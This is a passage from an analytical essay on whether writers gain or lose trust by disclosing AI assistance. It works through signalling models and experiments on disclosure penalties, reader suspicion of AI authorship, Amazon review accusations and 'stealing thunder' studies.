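| L | Dishonest users who disclose | Probability of honesty after disclosure | Disclosure score | Silence score |
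|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0.55 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 43% | 0.70 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 11% | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0% | 1.00 | −2.0 | −0.7 |

The more readers dislike AI use, the more they can infer about a writer's honesty from an admission of it. If readers hardly mind, almost everyone who uses AI admits it, so an admission reveals little. If they mind very much, only honest writers admit it, because doing so loses them more trust than their honesty earns back.

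On these assumptions, an honest writer never gains more trust from disclosure than from silence, because dishonest writers would copy her if she did. She can gain more trust by disclosing only if something else deters them, such as awkward questions, or if they haven't noticed that disclosure increases trust.

### Testing the other assumptions

How strongly disclosure signals honesty depends heavily on the gap between the two disclosure rates. If 60% of honest users and 40% of dishonest ones disclosed, the probability of honesty after disclosure would be 0.6 instead of 0.8. Even with suspicious readers, disclosing would then be better than not disclosing only if L were below 0.2w.

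The example also assumes that half of writers use AI. If the share is u and the original disclosure rates hold, disclosure is better if L is below 0.3w/(1 − u). This limit is 0.4w if a quarter of writers use AI, roughly the share of American workers who use it for writing and editing at work, and 3w if 90% do, close to the estimate for biomedical papers. Staying silent does little to protect a writer when readers assume that nearly everyone uses AI. But dishonest writers then have little reason to stay silent either, so the original disclosure rates probably wouldn't hold.

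Readers might also think that dishonest people are more likely to use AI. Suppose 20% of honest writers and 80% of dishonest ones use it. With the original disclosure rates, 80 honest and 80 dishonest writers disclose, so the probability of honesty stays at 0.5 because the credit for admitting AI use cancels the suspicion raised by using it.

A client who already trusts the consultant learns less from her admission. If he starts out 90% sure that she is honest, disclosure raises this only to about 97%, and disclosure is better than silence only if L is below roughly 0.15w.

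Readers may never learn the true disclosure rates. Spence's employer finds out how productive people are after hiring them, so experience corrects his mistaken beliefs about education. But a client rarely finds out which of the consultants who didn't mention AI used a chatbot, so he could believe for years that only dishonest people use AI, or that silence means no AI, without seeing evidence against it.

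Spence also had in mind people who are in the market too rarely to build a reputation for reliable signals. That describes a job applicant better than a consultant with regular clients. A consultant who expects to write ten more reports for the same client might accept a loss on this one so that he believes her later, and a patient dishonest consultant might do the same. The example leaves out this incentive. It also leaves out the chance of exposure, which would make silence riskier.

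Finally, the score adds honesty and AI use, which assumes that one can make up for the other. That may be reasonable when the client has only a small doubt about the consultant's skill. But a client who decides that the consultant can't do the job won't hire her again, however honest she seems.

### Admitting a little to hide a lot

The cases so far assume that writers admit either all of their AI use or none of it. But a dishonest consultant who had a chatbot draft half of a report could write that the chatbot "tidied the wording in places". She would look candid and lose little credit for her skill.

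The seller in Grossman's model can't lie. If he says that a box contains at least six apples, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because he would have said seven if there were seven. Similarly, a client can protect himself against vague statements about AI use by reading them as a sign of heavy use, but this doesn't protect him against false statements. Milgrom pointed out that his own result requires a buyer who can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which the client can't do.

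In this version of the 1,000-writer example, half of the AI users of each type used it lightly and half used it heavily. The original disclosure rates apply, except that the 100 dishonest heavy users who previously stayed silent now claim light use.

| What the writer says | Honest | Dishonest | Probability of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I used AI heavily" | 100 | 25 | 0.80 |
| "I used AI lightly" | 100 | 125 | 0.44 |
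| Nothing | 300 | 350 | 0.46 |

If readers know that some heavy users claim light use, that claim makes a writer look slightly less honest than silence does. Readers then doubt even the 100 honest light users, who told the truth. An admission of heavy use remains good evidence of honesty, because nobody gains by faking it. If readers don't know, the 100 dishonest writers get full credit for honesty and lose only as much trust for using AI as a light user would.

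Even a writer who says nothing false can choose which uses of AI to mention. Milgrom considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts, and found that the salesman picks the most favourable ones. The buyer then assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he heard. Similarly, a client who reads a two-line disclosure that mentions only spelling and formatting could assume that any other uses were probably harder to admit.

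If a consultant tells a client which chapters of a report a chatbot drafted, the client can question her about the ones she says she wrote herself. She could also give him her chat history, although that wouldn't rule out her having used a second account.

Grossman suggested that a seller who can't prove quality directly can offer a warranty instead. Buyers can't easily verify how well a car was built, but they can see whether it breaks down. Similarly, the consultant could promise to refund part of her fee for every reference that turns out not to exist. This would cost her little if she had checked them all and could cost her a lot if she hadn't, so it meets Spence's condition. It would show that she had been careful with the references, but not how much of the report she wrote herself.

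## How far disclosure lowers trust, and why

In most experiments, people trust someone less after learning that AI helped with their work. The drop ranges from almost nothing for a work email to about a fifth for a graphic designer. Researchers have proposed several reasons, but the evidence for each is much weaker than the evidence that trust falls.

### Thirteen experiments with one result

*The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments. In all of them, people trusted someone who disclosed AI use less than someone who didn't. The more than 5,000 participants included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors, according to the university's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025). The tasks ranged from routine emails to tax refund estimates and graphic design, according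 to *I Use AI at Work*, an article the two researchers wrote for EGADE, a Mexican business school.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

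These figures appear to be falls in average ratings, so they depend on how the researchers numbered the scale. A drop from 5 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 20%. If the same seven answers were numbered from 0 to 6, the drop would be from 4 to 3, or 25%. A 20% fall could come from every client trusting the designer a little less, so it doesn't show that one client in five stopped trusting the designer.

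*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) gives fuller figures for a later experiment, in which 94 people imagined working for a warehouse company and saw a letter from its managing director dismissing a coworker. Some participants saw that ChatGPT had drafted the letter, while the others saw only a loading wheel, with no mention of AI. Participants then answered questions such as whether they would be comfortable giving the director a critical task they couldn't monitor, which is close to the 1995 definition of trust.

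Average trust was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a fall of 15%. The difference is 0.46 standard deviations, so if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who hadn't heard about ChatGPT would trust the director more about 63% of the time. The study had only 94 participants, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.87 standard deviations. People may also object to AI more in a dismissal letter than in a report about warehouses.

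Glessmer (2025), who writes a blog about teaching, notes that students in the grading experiment trusted a professor who disclosed using AI less than one who said nothing or one who disclosed using a teaching assistant. A professor with an assistant also hands over work, so the students can't have objected only to someone else doing part of the professor's job.

### Attempts to remove the penalty

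Some disclosures in the Arizona experiments used gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed what the AI produced. Ober reports that trust still fell each time. According to EGADE, describing AI as just a tool didn't prevent the fall either. These results don't rule out the possibility that gentler wording makes the fall smaller.

*The transparency dilemma* also found that people had less trust in a person who used AI than in an autonomous AI that performed the same task. This suggests that the penalty is not simply algorithm aversion, a general distrust of algorithms because they might make mistakes. If it were, people should trust the person at least as much as the AI, since the person might catch some of its mistakes.

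The paper's explanation, quoted by Glessmer, is "role ambiguity". A client who receives a report from a consultant who used a chatbot can't tell which of them chose the assumptions or checked the arithmetic, whereas a client who orders the report directly from a chatbot knows what wrote it.

People in the Arizona comparison rated the AI itself, so this result need not conflict with the findings of Sahebi and colleagues. Their participants rated JT, and gave the worst ratings when JT had sent a message written entirely by AI.

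In an analysis that pooled the 13 experiments, disclosure lowered trust less among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, though it still lowered it. Familiarity with AI and frequent use of it made no such difference. A consultant therefore can't assume that a client who often uses chatbots will take her disclosure well, since his opinion of their output seems to matter more.

### Penalties for emails, stories and music

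The penalty for JT varied widely within one experiment. AI assistance lowered JT's trustworthiness by about 0.16 standard deviations for the work email and 0.68 for the social media post. When AI wrote the whole message, trustworthiness fell by about 1.1 for both. The drop of 0.46 in the warehouse experiment lies between the two results for assistance.

After rating JT, participants said it was important to disclose AI help with writing (an average of 5.40 on a scale from 1 to 7). Asked how a disclosure would change their view of a text, they gave an average of 4.17, on a scale where 1 meant much more negatively, 4 meant no change and 7 meant much more positively. Yet those who had read about AI involvement had, on the whole, just given JT lower ratings. Sahebi and colleagues call this a "disclosure paradox", because people ask for openness and then penalise it.

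The paradox is weaker than it sounds. Participants were asked about AI that *helped* someone write, and in the work email this kind of help made no detectable difference to JT's ratings, so for emails they predicted their own reaction fairly well. An average near 4 can also hide people who would think much less of a text and others who would think more of it. The researchers inferred the paradox by comparing these general answers with JT's ratings, and did not ask anyone to predict their reaction to JT's message.

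People can, without contradiction, want information that may lower their opinion of something. A diner may want the menu to say which dishes come from the freezer in order to avoid them. About 8% of the themes in participants' written comments on disclosure concerned letting readers judge a text for themselves or verify its facts. Someone who wants disclosure for that reason would naturally react to it.

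People also rate creative writing lower when they believe that an AI model wrote it or helped with it than when they believe that a person wrote it alone. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports this result from 16 experiments with a total of 27,491 participants. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried changing a story's perspective, giving the AI human qualities and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty.

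Those participants were judging a piece of writing and didn't have to rely on its author for anything, so the 6.2% is not directly comparable with the 16% for the professor. Reactions to a work and to its creator can also differ. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* describes three experiments and a field survey that compared people who created something with AI and people who created it with another person. Ratings of the work didn't reliably differ, but the creators who had worked with AI got worse ratings. All of McGuire's creators had help, which may be why the work made with AI wasn't rated lower.

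Researchers had found that AI labels lowered trust in news even before ChatGPT was released. In an article for UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, Luca Cian describes two experiments from a 2022 paper he co-wrote. More than 4,000 people took part, and they trusted a story 7 to 14 percentage points less when it was labeled "AI-generated".

This happened with both true and false stories. The label therefore did some good as well as harm, since readers are better off being more doubtful of a false story. Readers may also have taken the label to mean more automation than a newsroom would normally use. Sahebi and colleagues cite work by Altay and Gilardi in which people doubted AI-labeled headlines because they assumed no human had overseen them. A journalist who admits that a chatbot wrote her first draft is disclosing less automation than that.

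In the experiment with Hans Zimmer and the music student, disclosing AI use substantially lowered both composers' perceived prestige and creative competence, according to Florida International University's *AI may boost productivity* (2026). Carnevale and his colleagues Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent thought that fame could either reduce or increase the harm. Audiences might give a celebrated artist the benefit of the doubt and call the AI use innovative, or they might hold the artist to a higher standard because the artist's reputation rests on originality. Zimmer has said that he personally wouldn't use AI to compose, so the disclosure may have struck some of his fans as especially out of character.

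In the experiment with the advertising employee, participants were also less inclined to seek out a colleague who relied on AI. This is a more practical consequence than a lower rating, although participants only reported what they would do.

The next table sets the main results side by side. The percentages for the managing director and JT come from the average ratings.

| Source | What people judged | Comparison | Fall |
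|---|---|---|---|
| *The transparency dilemma* | Trust in a professor, firms and designers | No disclosure | 16%, 18% and 20% |
| Schilke and Reimann (2026) | Trust in a managing director | No mention of AI | 15% |
| Sahebi and colleagues, AI-assisted post | JT's trustworthiness | Statement that JT used no AI | 14% |
| Sahebi and colleagues, AI-assisted email | JT's trustworthiness | Statement that JT used no AI | 3% (not significant) |
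| Raj and colleagues | Creative writing | Human author alone | 6.2% |
| UVA Darden | Trust in news stories | Human reporting | 7 to 14 percentage points |

### Legitimacy as an explanation

*The transparency dilemma* explains the penalty through legitimacy. People still expect writing, thinking and inventing to involve human effort, and a person who discloses AI use admits departing from that expectation. Glessmer also points out that breaking the rules seems to lose much more trust than following them earns. A client gives the consultant almost no credit for writing her own report, since he expects it. This would explain why the advertising employee who made a point of avoiding AI did no better than the one who stayed silent.

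In the 2026 follow-up, Schilke and Reimann try to break this explanation into steps. They start from three kinds of legitimacy distinguished by the sociologist Mark Suchman, and match each one to a judgement that people might make about a colleague who uses AI:

- **Cognitive legitimacy** means that a practice seems normal. The matching judgement is typicality, or how usual the person's way of working is for the job.
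- **Pragmatic legitimacy** means that the person seems useful to those who depend on the work. Here the judgement is commitment, which covers dedication to the job and a sense of responsibility for it.
- **Moral legitimacy** means that the action seems right. The researchers match it to authenticity, or whether the work is sincere and reflects the person's own judgement.

They propose that typicality comes first, because people notice quickly and without much thought that something is unusual. The surprise then leads them to think harder about commitment and authenticity. In the consultant's case, the client would first find it odd that a chatbot drafted half the report. He would then wonder how seriously she took the job and whether the advice was really hers, and these doubts would lower his trust.

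The first of the two studies looked at how people explain their objections. Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had told them she used ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Only the 76 who had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate explained them. The other 54, or 42%, had no concerns. The study therefore describes how critics of AI use think, and can't show how a typical colleague would react. The question was also ambiguous because it asked whether the woman's disclosure was appropriate, and someone with no objection to ChatGPT might still think she shouldn't tell acquaintances how her company hires.

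The 76 critics then read a definition of each kind of legitimacy and explained how the acquaintance might have violated it. ChatGPT scored their answers from 1 to 10 for each of the three judgements, and the researchers checked the scoring. The expected judgement scored highest for each kind of legitimacy. Typicality averaged 5.63 in answers about cognitive legitimacy, commitment 6.80 in those about pragmatic legitimacy, and authenticity 7.89 in those about moral legitimacy. No other judgement averaged more than 3.4.

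But the definitions strongly suggested the answers. Participants were told that cognitive legitimacy is about "common practice", and many replied that using ChatGPT wasn't common practice. They were told that moral legitimacy involves being sincere, and then wrote about insincerity. The researchers acknowledge that the questions may have primed people, and suggest collecting unprompted reactions in future. The study shows that people can express these objections when asked for them, but it doesn't show that the objections lower trust.

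### Did lower commitment cause lower trust?

Schilke and Reimann designed the warehouse experiment to test the sequence. Before answering questions about trust, participants rated how typical the managing director's work practices were, how authentic he was and how committed he was to his job. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In separate analyses of each rating, lower commitment accounted for a fall of 0.63 points in trust, lower authenticity for 0.52 and lower typicality for 0.37. When the researchers included all three ratings in one analysis, typicality had almost no separate link with trust, as one would expect if it affected trust through the other two.

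Because the researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, the experiment shows that learning about ChatGPT lowered each of the ratings. It doesn't show that one rating changed another. A participant who was annoyed by the ChatGPT letter might have marked the director down on everything, including his commitment, and the analysis would look much the same. Schilke and Reimann caution that their design can't establish the order of the steps. A second experiment found the same pattern, but it used the same design and so has the same limitation.

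A better test would change one of the steps directly. For example, some participants could read that the director spent two hours revising ChatGPT's draft. If trust falls because people doubt his commitment, it should fall less among these participants. The earlier experiments did something similar when they mentioned human review, and trust still fell, so doubts about commitment probably aren't the whole explanation.

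Some evidence counts against the typicality explanation, which holds that people object to AI use because it is unusual. If that is the reason, the penalty should fade as AI becomes common, as Schilke and Reimann say it may, and it should already be smaller among people who use AI a lot. But Schilke and Reimann's earlier work found no such difference. The penalty for creative writing also persisted through experiments that ran from March 2023 to June 2024, while AI use was spreading quickly.

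Perhaps people can find AI normal in their own work without accepting it in someone else's. A student who writes essays with a chatbot may still feel that marking them is the professor's job. EGADE describes this as a form of hypocrisy, in which people criticise others for using AI while using it themselves. If so, the legitimacy of AI use depends on what people think a professor or consultant ought to do, and it could lag well behind what most of them do.

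### Effort or authenticity?

Other researchers have reached similar explanations without the three-part theory. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* attributes the penalty in the creative writing experiments to authenticity, and FIU quotes Carnevale as calling it "the key mechanism" in his experiments. McGuire found that people thought creators put in less effort when they worked with AI than when they worked with another person. This may also explain why the students preferred a teaching assistant to AI, if they assumed that supervising an assistant takes more effort.

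Participants' comments on JT's message suggest that authenticity matters more than effort. Inauthenticity or insincerity was the most common complaint, making up about 13% of the themes in the comments, while laziness made up only 1.9%. But the participants had just answered eight questions about authenticity and none about effort, so authenticity was probably already on their minds. In the warehouse experiment, the estimates for commitment and authenticity are too imprecise to show which mattered more.

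How far disclosure lowers trust may depend on what the audience wants from the work. Someone reading a poem may want to know that another person felt something, and careful editing can't make that true of a chatbot's poem. A consultant's client mainly needs the figures to be right, so he should care more about whether she took trouble over them, which she can show by explaining how she checked them.

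One result doesn't fit either explanation neatly. The advertising employee in Carnevale's study lost some standing after disclosing AI use for administrative tasks only, though slightly less than after disclosing it for creative work. Using AI to schedule a meeting doesn't make an advertisement any less authentic, and few people would call it shirking. Participants may have suspected that the employee used AI for much more than they admitted. They may also have had a vaguer dislike of people who use AI, which would affect their answers to questions about effort or authenticity but wouldn't be explained by them.

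### Could these experiments detect an honesty gain?

Schilke, quoted by Ober, describes the result as a trade-off in which the penalty for what someone reveals may outweigh the benefit of being open. An experiment that compares disclosure with silence measures only the net result of the two, as in the example of 1,000 writers.

To measure the two parts separately, researchers would need some participants to learn about the AI from a neutral source, with no suggestion that the writer had hidden it. Comparing this group with one that heard nothing about AI would measure the trust lost through AI use, and comparing it with one that heard about the AI from the writer would measure the trust gained by being honest about it. Sahebi and colleagues told people neutrally, but had no group that heard it from JT. In the warehouse experiment, participants saw that ChatGPT had drafted the letter, which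 isn't quite the same as watching the director choose to tell them.

The comparison groups also make staying silent about AI use look better than it might elsewhere. A participant who sees a loading wheel has no reason to think of ChatGPT. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment on public health messages, readers didn't suspect AI when nobody mentioned it. Such experiments therefore test disclosure on unsuspecting readers, with whom it is least likely to help.

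In *The transparency dilemma*, disclosure lowered trust even when people already knew that AI was involved. This result comes closer to isolating the effect of honesty, because the disclosure told these people nothing new about the work. If they had responded mainly to the candour, their trust should have risen. But a disclosure can also draw attention to something people knew but hadn't thought much about, and EGADE warns that openness may invite this kind of scrutiny. A client may know that his consultant has a chatbot subscription but not think about it until she mentions it.

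Trust also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. A compulsory admission earns no credit for honesty, so if voluntary disclosure does earn some, it should lower trust less. That remains possible, but the fall in both cases suggests that any such credit was too small to offset the loss of trust.

The warehouse experiment also offers weak evidence that disclosure can raise trust. Trust fell by 0.43 points overall, but the analysis attributed a fall of 0.63 to lower perceived commitment alone. If both figures are on the same scale, something else raised trust by about 0.20. On that assumption, if the director had seemed equally committed in both versions, participants would have trusted him slightly more when they knew about ChatGPT.

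That is more likely a product of the method than an honesty gain. If annoyed participants rated the director lower on everything, the analysis would overstate the role of commitment and leave a positive remainder even if nobody gave him credit for honesty. The remainder is also small enough to be chance. Authenticity is arguably a better place to look for an honesty gain, because Schilke and Reimann define it partly in terms of sincerity and honesty. It fell when participants learned that ChatGPT had been used.

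*The transparency dilemma* found that trust falls further when a third party reveals a person's AI use than when the person discloses it. The difference doesn't show whether admitting AI use earns any credit, because it also includes the blame for having kept it quiet.

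## What readers assume when nothing is said

A consultant who doesn't mention AI keeps her client's full trust only if he assumes she wrote the report herself. In the example of 1,000 writers, changing that assumption alone reversed whether disclosure or silence earned more trust. Experiments show that people do make this assumption about ordinary messages, although a short reminder about chatbots can make them doubt it.

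### Most people assume a human author

In November 2024, Zhu and Molnar asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex (*Blissful (A)Ignorance*, 2025). The email was a thank-you from a close friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter from a data analyst or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, and the researchers edited them lightly. Neither the invitation nor the instructions mentioned AI, because the researchers didn't want participants to start out thinking about it.

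After reading the email, one group learned nothing more about it. The other three groups read a short description of chatbots. They then learned that Alex had written every word, that Alex had generated the whole message with a chatbot and changed nothing, or that it could be either. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, trustworthiness, intelligence and diligence. Zhu and Molnar standardised the ratings, so that 0 is the average for each scenario, and combined them into one score:

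| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex | Compared with "Alex wrote it", in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.07 higher (not significant) |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 | |
| It could be either | 0.13 | 0.43 lower |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 | 1.69 lower |

People who knew nothing about the email's origin thought as well of Alex as people who knew Alex had written it. The penalty for AI was even larger than the one JT received for a message written entirely by AI. But Alex had handed over the whole job, including the thank-you note, whereas the consultant corrected and partly rewrote the chatbot's output.

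Zhu and Molnar also estimated how strongly the unsure group suspected AI, by assuming that an unsure reader's impression is a weighted average of the impressions in the two groups that knew the answer. If p is the probability that the reader assigns to AI, then 0.13 = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94), which makes p about 19%. The same calculation gives roughly zero for the people who knew nothing, and at most 6% within the margin of error.

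Zhu and Molnar think these figures are too low, because 46% of their participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But someone who used a chatbot once in that time may have sent a hundred other messages without one, and editing a message is not the same as generating all of it. So 19% could be about right, or even too high, though zero is too low on any reasonable estimate.

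Participants didn't think AI writing was rare. On average, they guessed that 42% of Americans had used a chatbot to write or edit messages at some point, as had 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes a different study, in which people expected others to use such tools more often than they would themselves. Apparently, readers can think that many people write with AI and still not wonder whether the email in front of them was written that way.

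Seven months later, Zhu and Molnar ran a second experiment with 654 Americans to see whether people had become more sceptical. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that the new messages included a social media post about an internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, and a dating profile. This time participants also judged how much mental effort the sender had put in, and those who knew nothing about the message's origin assumed as much as those who knew a person had written it. The other results matched those of the first experiment.

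In his summary of both experiments for the University of Michigan, Molnar reports that even people who used AI at least every other day assumed a human author when they were told nothing about AI use. They penalised Alex slightly less than others did when they knew about the AI.

Zhu and Molnar suggest several reasons for this trust. People may feel that a false accusation is worse than a little naivety, or they may prefer to think well of those close to them, which would fit the lower guesses for friends. But neither reason explains why raising the possibility of AI lowered the ratings by half a standard deviation compared with saying nothing. The simplest explanation is that most people hadn't thought of AI.

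### The replicant effect

Researchers had studied suspicion of AI writing well before ChatGPT. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, ran three experiments with the profiles that Airbnb hosts write about themselves. Participants trusted hosts less if a label attributed the profile to AI or if they suspected AI themselves, but only when they thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Jakesch and colleagues called this the replicant effect. (Replicants are the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.)

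The mixture of AI-written and host-written profiles may matter because it lets guests compare hosts. A host who uses AI seems to have taken less trouble than hosts who write their own profiles, but if every host uses AI, guests can't learn anything about a particular host from it.

Later writers have used the term more loosely. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) defines it as a fall in trust when someone suspects AI use, without mentioning a mixture, and lists later findings from chats, online dating and email. The email study is better evidence about disclosure than about suspicion, because recipients trusted the sender less after the researchers told them AI was involved.

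Almost every inbox now holds a mixture of human and AI writing, but readers probably don't become suspicious of a message unless they have some reason to think about that mixture as they read. Zhu and Molnar's participants didn't doubt Alex, even though they believed that about four in ten Americans had written messages with AI.

Two preregistered experiments from October 2026 gave people such a reason. Cao, of Shenzhen University, and Li, of Cardiff Business School, published them in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, and Lee (2026) describes them in Korean in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*. In the first experiment, 546 people played an instructor receiving an apology from a student on an online learning platform. In the second, 561 people played a teacher receiving a thank-you letter. Most participants were Chinese students aged 18 to 24. The message contained a clear cue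 that AI had been involved, an ambiguous cue or no cue.

People rated messages with a cue as less sincere, and clearer cues lowered the ratings more. Leaving aside variation due to other parts of the design, the cue explained about 14% of the variation in sincerity ratings for the apology and 9% for the thank-you letter. Those are medium or larger effects by the usual standards in social science.

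Before the task, some participants also watched a 90-second video about people using AI in everyday conversation. These participants were more suspicious of a later message that contained no cue, so they rated it less sincere. In the thank-you experiment, their doubts also made them less willing to return the kindness. Cao and Li call this the sequential replicant effect. As Lee notes, the participants were young people playing a role rather than judging messages from friends or family, and nobody knows how long the doubts would last.

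This kind of suspicion can hurt writers who have never used AI. News of the Australian refund may remind a client of AI much as the 90-second video did for its viewers, and he may then look harder at the next report he opens, whoever wrote it. Disclosure could have the same effect. If the consultant admits that a chatbot drafted half of this report, the client may doubt the next one, which she writes alone. This effect of disclosure is conjecture, because Cao and Li used a video, not an admission, to make people think of AI.

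### Accusations in Amazon reviews

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided whether to bring up AI. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, looked for readers who brought it up themselves. In late February and early March 2026, Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestselling books in eight Amazon categories.

A language model, GPT-5.2, scored each review from 1 to 10 for how prominently the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. Its instructions were to ignore mentions of AI that only reflected the book's subject. Dibia counted a score of 5 or more as suspicion:

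| Category | Critical reviews | Reviews voicing suspicion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 37 | 13 | 35.1% |
| Gardening | 141 | 8 | 5.7% |
| Computer security | 111 | 6 | 5.4% |
| AI and semantics | 131 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Machine theory | 99 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Motivational self-help | 110 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Programming languages | 104 | 1 | 1.0% |
| American history | 130 | 1 | 0.8% |
| All | 863 | 38 | 4.4% |

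The scoring seems reliable. A second model gave the same suspicion score for 99% of a sample of reviews, and a human who couldn't see the scores agreed with the model's verdict on 49 of 50 reviews. But the model had flagged 38 of those 50, so this check was better at catching false alarms than missed suspicions. On closer reading, two of the 38 didn't accuse the book of being AI-written. They were the only two flagged reviews in motivational self-help, so suspicion appeared in seven categories, not the eight the paper reports.

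Of the remaining 36 reviewers, eight mainly cited the style of the prose as the reason for their suspicion and seven cited shallow content, while seven gave no evidence. Only seven relied mainly on something more concrete. Four of them had noticed AI output in the book itself, such as the pictures in a colouring book, and three doubted that the author existed. One of these three, reviewing a herb guide, also said it had photos of the wrong plants.

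Two reviewers accused books from 2018 and 2019 of being AI-generated, though both were published before ChatGPT was released. Dibia concludes that some reviewers use "AI-generated" just to mean formulaic. Reviewers who suspected AI also complained much more about shallow content than other critical reviewers did, by 0.90 standard deviations. Disappointed readers may blame AI, or readers who suspect AI may become harsher, and we can't tell from the reviews which happens more.

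The 4.4% is a share of prominent complaints, so it doesn't show how many readers suspected AI. Dibia took the reviews that Amazon ranked as most helpful and included extra one-star reviews. Someone who suspected AI but enjoyed the book probably gave it five stars and isn't in the count. The suspicion also didn't visibly hurt sales. Half of the critical reviewers of *The ChatGPT Millionaire* accused it of AI use, but it had 4.1 stars overall, and books that drew suspicion ranked about as high in their categories as books that didn't. However, the study included only bestsellers, so it would have missed any book that suspicion had ruined.

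### When silence is safe and when it looks suspicious

The experiments and the reviews are consistent if suspicion depends mostly on whether something makes a reader think of AI, and much less on how common the reader believes AI writing to be. If so, not disclosing AI use is safest in an ordinary, well-written message to someone with no particular reason to suspect it. High stakes alone don't seem to change this. In Zhu and Molnar's unsure group, the implied probability of AI was lowest for the data analyst's cover letter, at 14%. But those participants were only imagining that they were hiring, and a recruiter who reads hundreds of such letters may be warier.

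Skill at recognising AI writing helps readers only when they are looking for it. Most people have little of this skill. Dibia cites six experiments in which participants identified AI-written self-presentations 50 to 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* concludes from this that readers who distrust text that sounds like AI are probably wrong as often as they are right. Other work Dibia cites found that people who write with AI every day do much better, at least with non-fiction. But the frequent users in Zhu and Molnar's experiments didn't suspect Alex, whose emails were written almost entirely by ChatGPT.

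A client who uses chatbots all day may therefore read several of the consultant's reports without wondering whether AI helped write them. But if something later makes him suspect it, he is better able than most to recognise AI writing, and he can go back and check the earlier reports.

Silence is riskier where readers are already alert to AI. Molnar, in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, gives academia as the obvious example. He told Dolan that some instructors see AI in writing that may be entirely human, and that students have sued after colleges failed or expelled them on suspicion of using it. A student who says nothing about AI can't count on the trust that Alex received. The author of a self-published book about making money with ChatGPT can't either, because the subject reminds readers of AI.

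The content of a message matters too. Dunn (2026) reports in *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* that people question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages more than negative ones. This may be because people have more reason to fake warmth than hostility. If so, the consultant's figures are less likely to arouse suspicion than a gushing cover letter.

Her report is still more exposed than one of Alex's emails, which ran to about 230 words. The client may spend days with it and pass it to colleagues, any of whom might notice a change of style or a reference they can't trace. A single discovery like that could lead the client to reread everything else for signs of AI.

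None of these studies tracked suspicion over several years with a constant method, so it is hard to say whether it is rising. Zhu and Molnar came closest and found no sign of an increase over seven months, but they changed the messages between their two experiments, and the second took place around mid-2025. Dibia collected the reviews over just eight days, though the counts could serve as a baseline for a later study. Suspicion has probably grown most where people often see obvious AI writing or argue about it, as in universities and parts of the book trade. It may have hardly changed among friends and regular colleagues.

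## Disclosing first compared with being found out

A consultant who doesn't disclose her AI use risks having her client hear about it from someone else. Lawyers, politicians and companies have long tried to limit the damage from an awkward fact by revealing it before an opponent could, a tactic psychologists call "stealing thunder."

### Stealing thunder

In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993), 257 college students read or listened to an assault trial in which the defendant had previous convictions for the same crime. Some students never heard about the convictions, some heard about them from the prosecutor, and others heard about them first from the defence lawyer. The convictions hurt the defendant's case less when the defence mentioned them first, and an experiment with a civil trial had a similar result.

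Later researchers found the same pattern outside the courtroom. In the main experiment of *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024), 201 Canadian undergraduates read about Brian, a politician who opposed corruption but whose team had accepted money from a banned donor. When an oversight committee revealed the donation, students rated Brian's trustworthiness at an average of 3.76 on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 4.75 when he revealed it himself, 5.63 when he also explained why he was coming forward, and 5.73 when he instead explained how his team had found the donation. Giving both explanations was no better than giving one.

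Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues then pooled this experiment with five others, with 1,573 participants in total. Confessing still led to better ratings than being exposed, and adding either explanation still made the confessor seem more trustworthy, though not more expert. These effects were small, each accounting for less than 2% of the variation in trustworthiness ratings.

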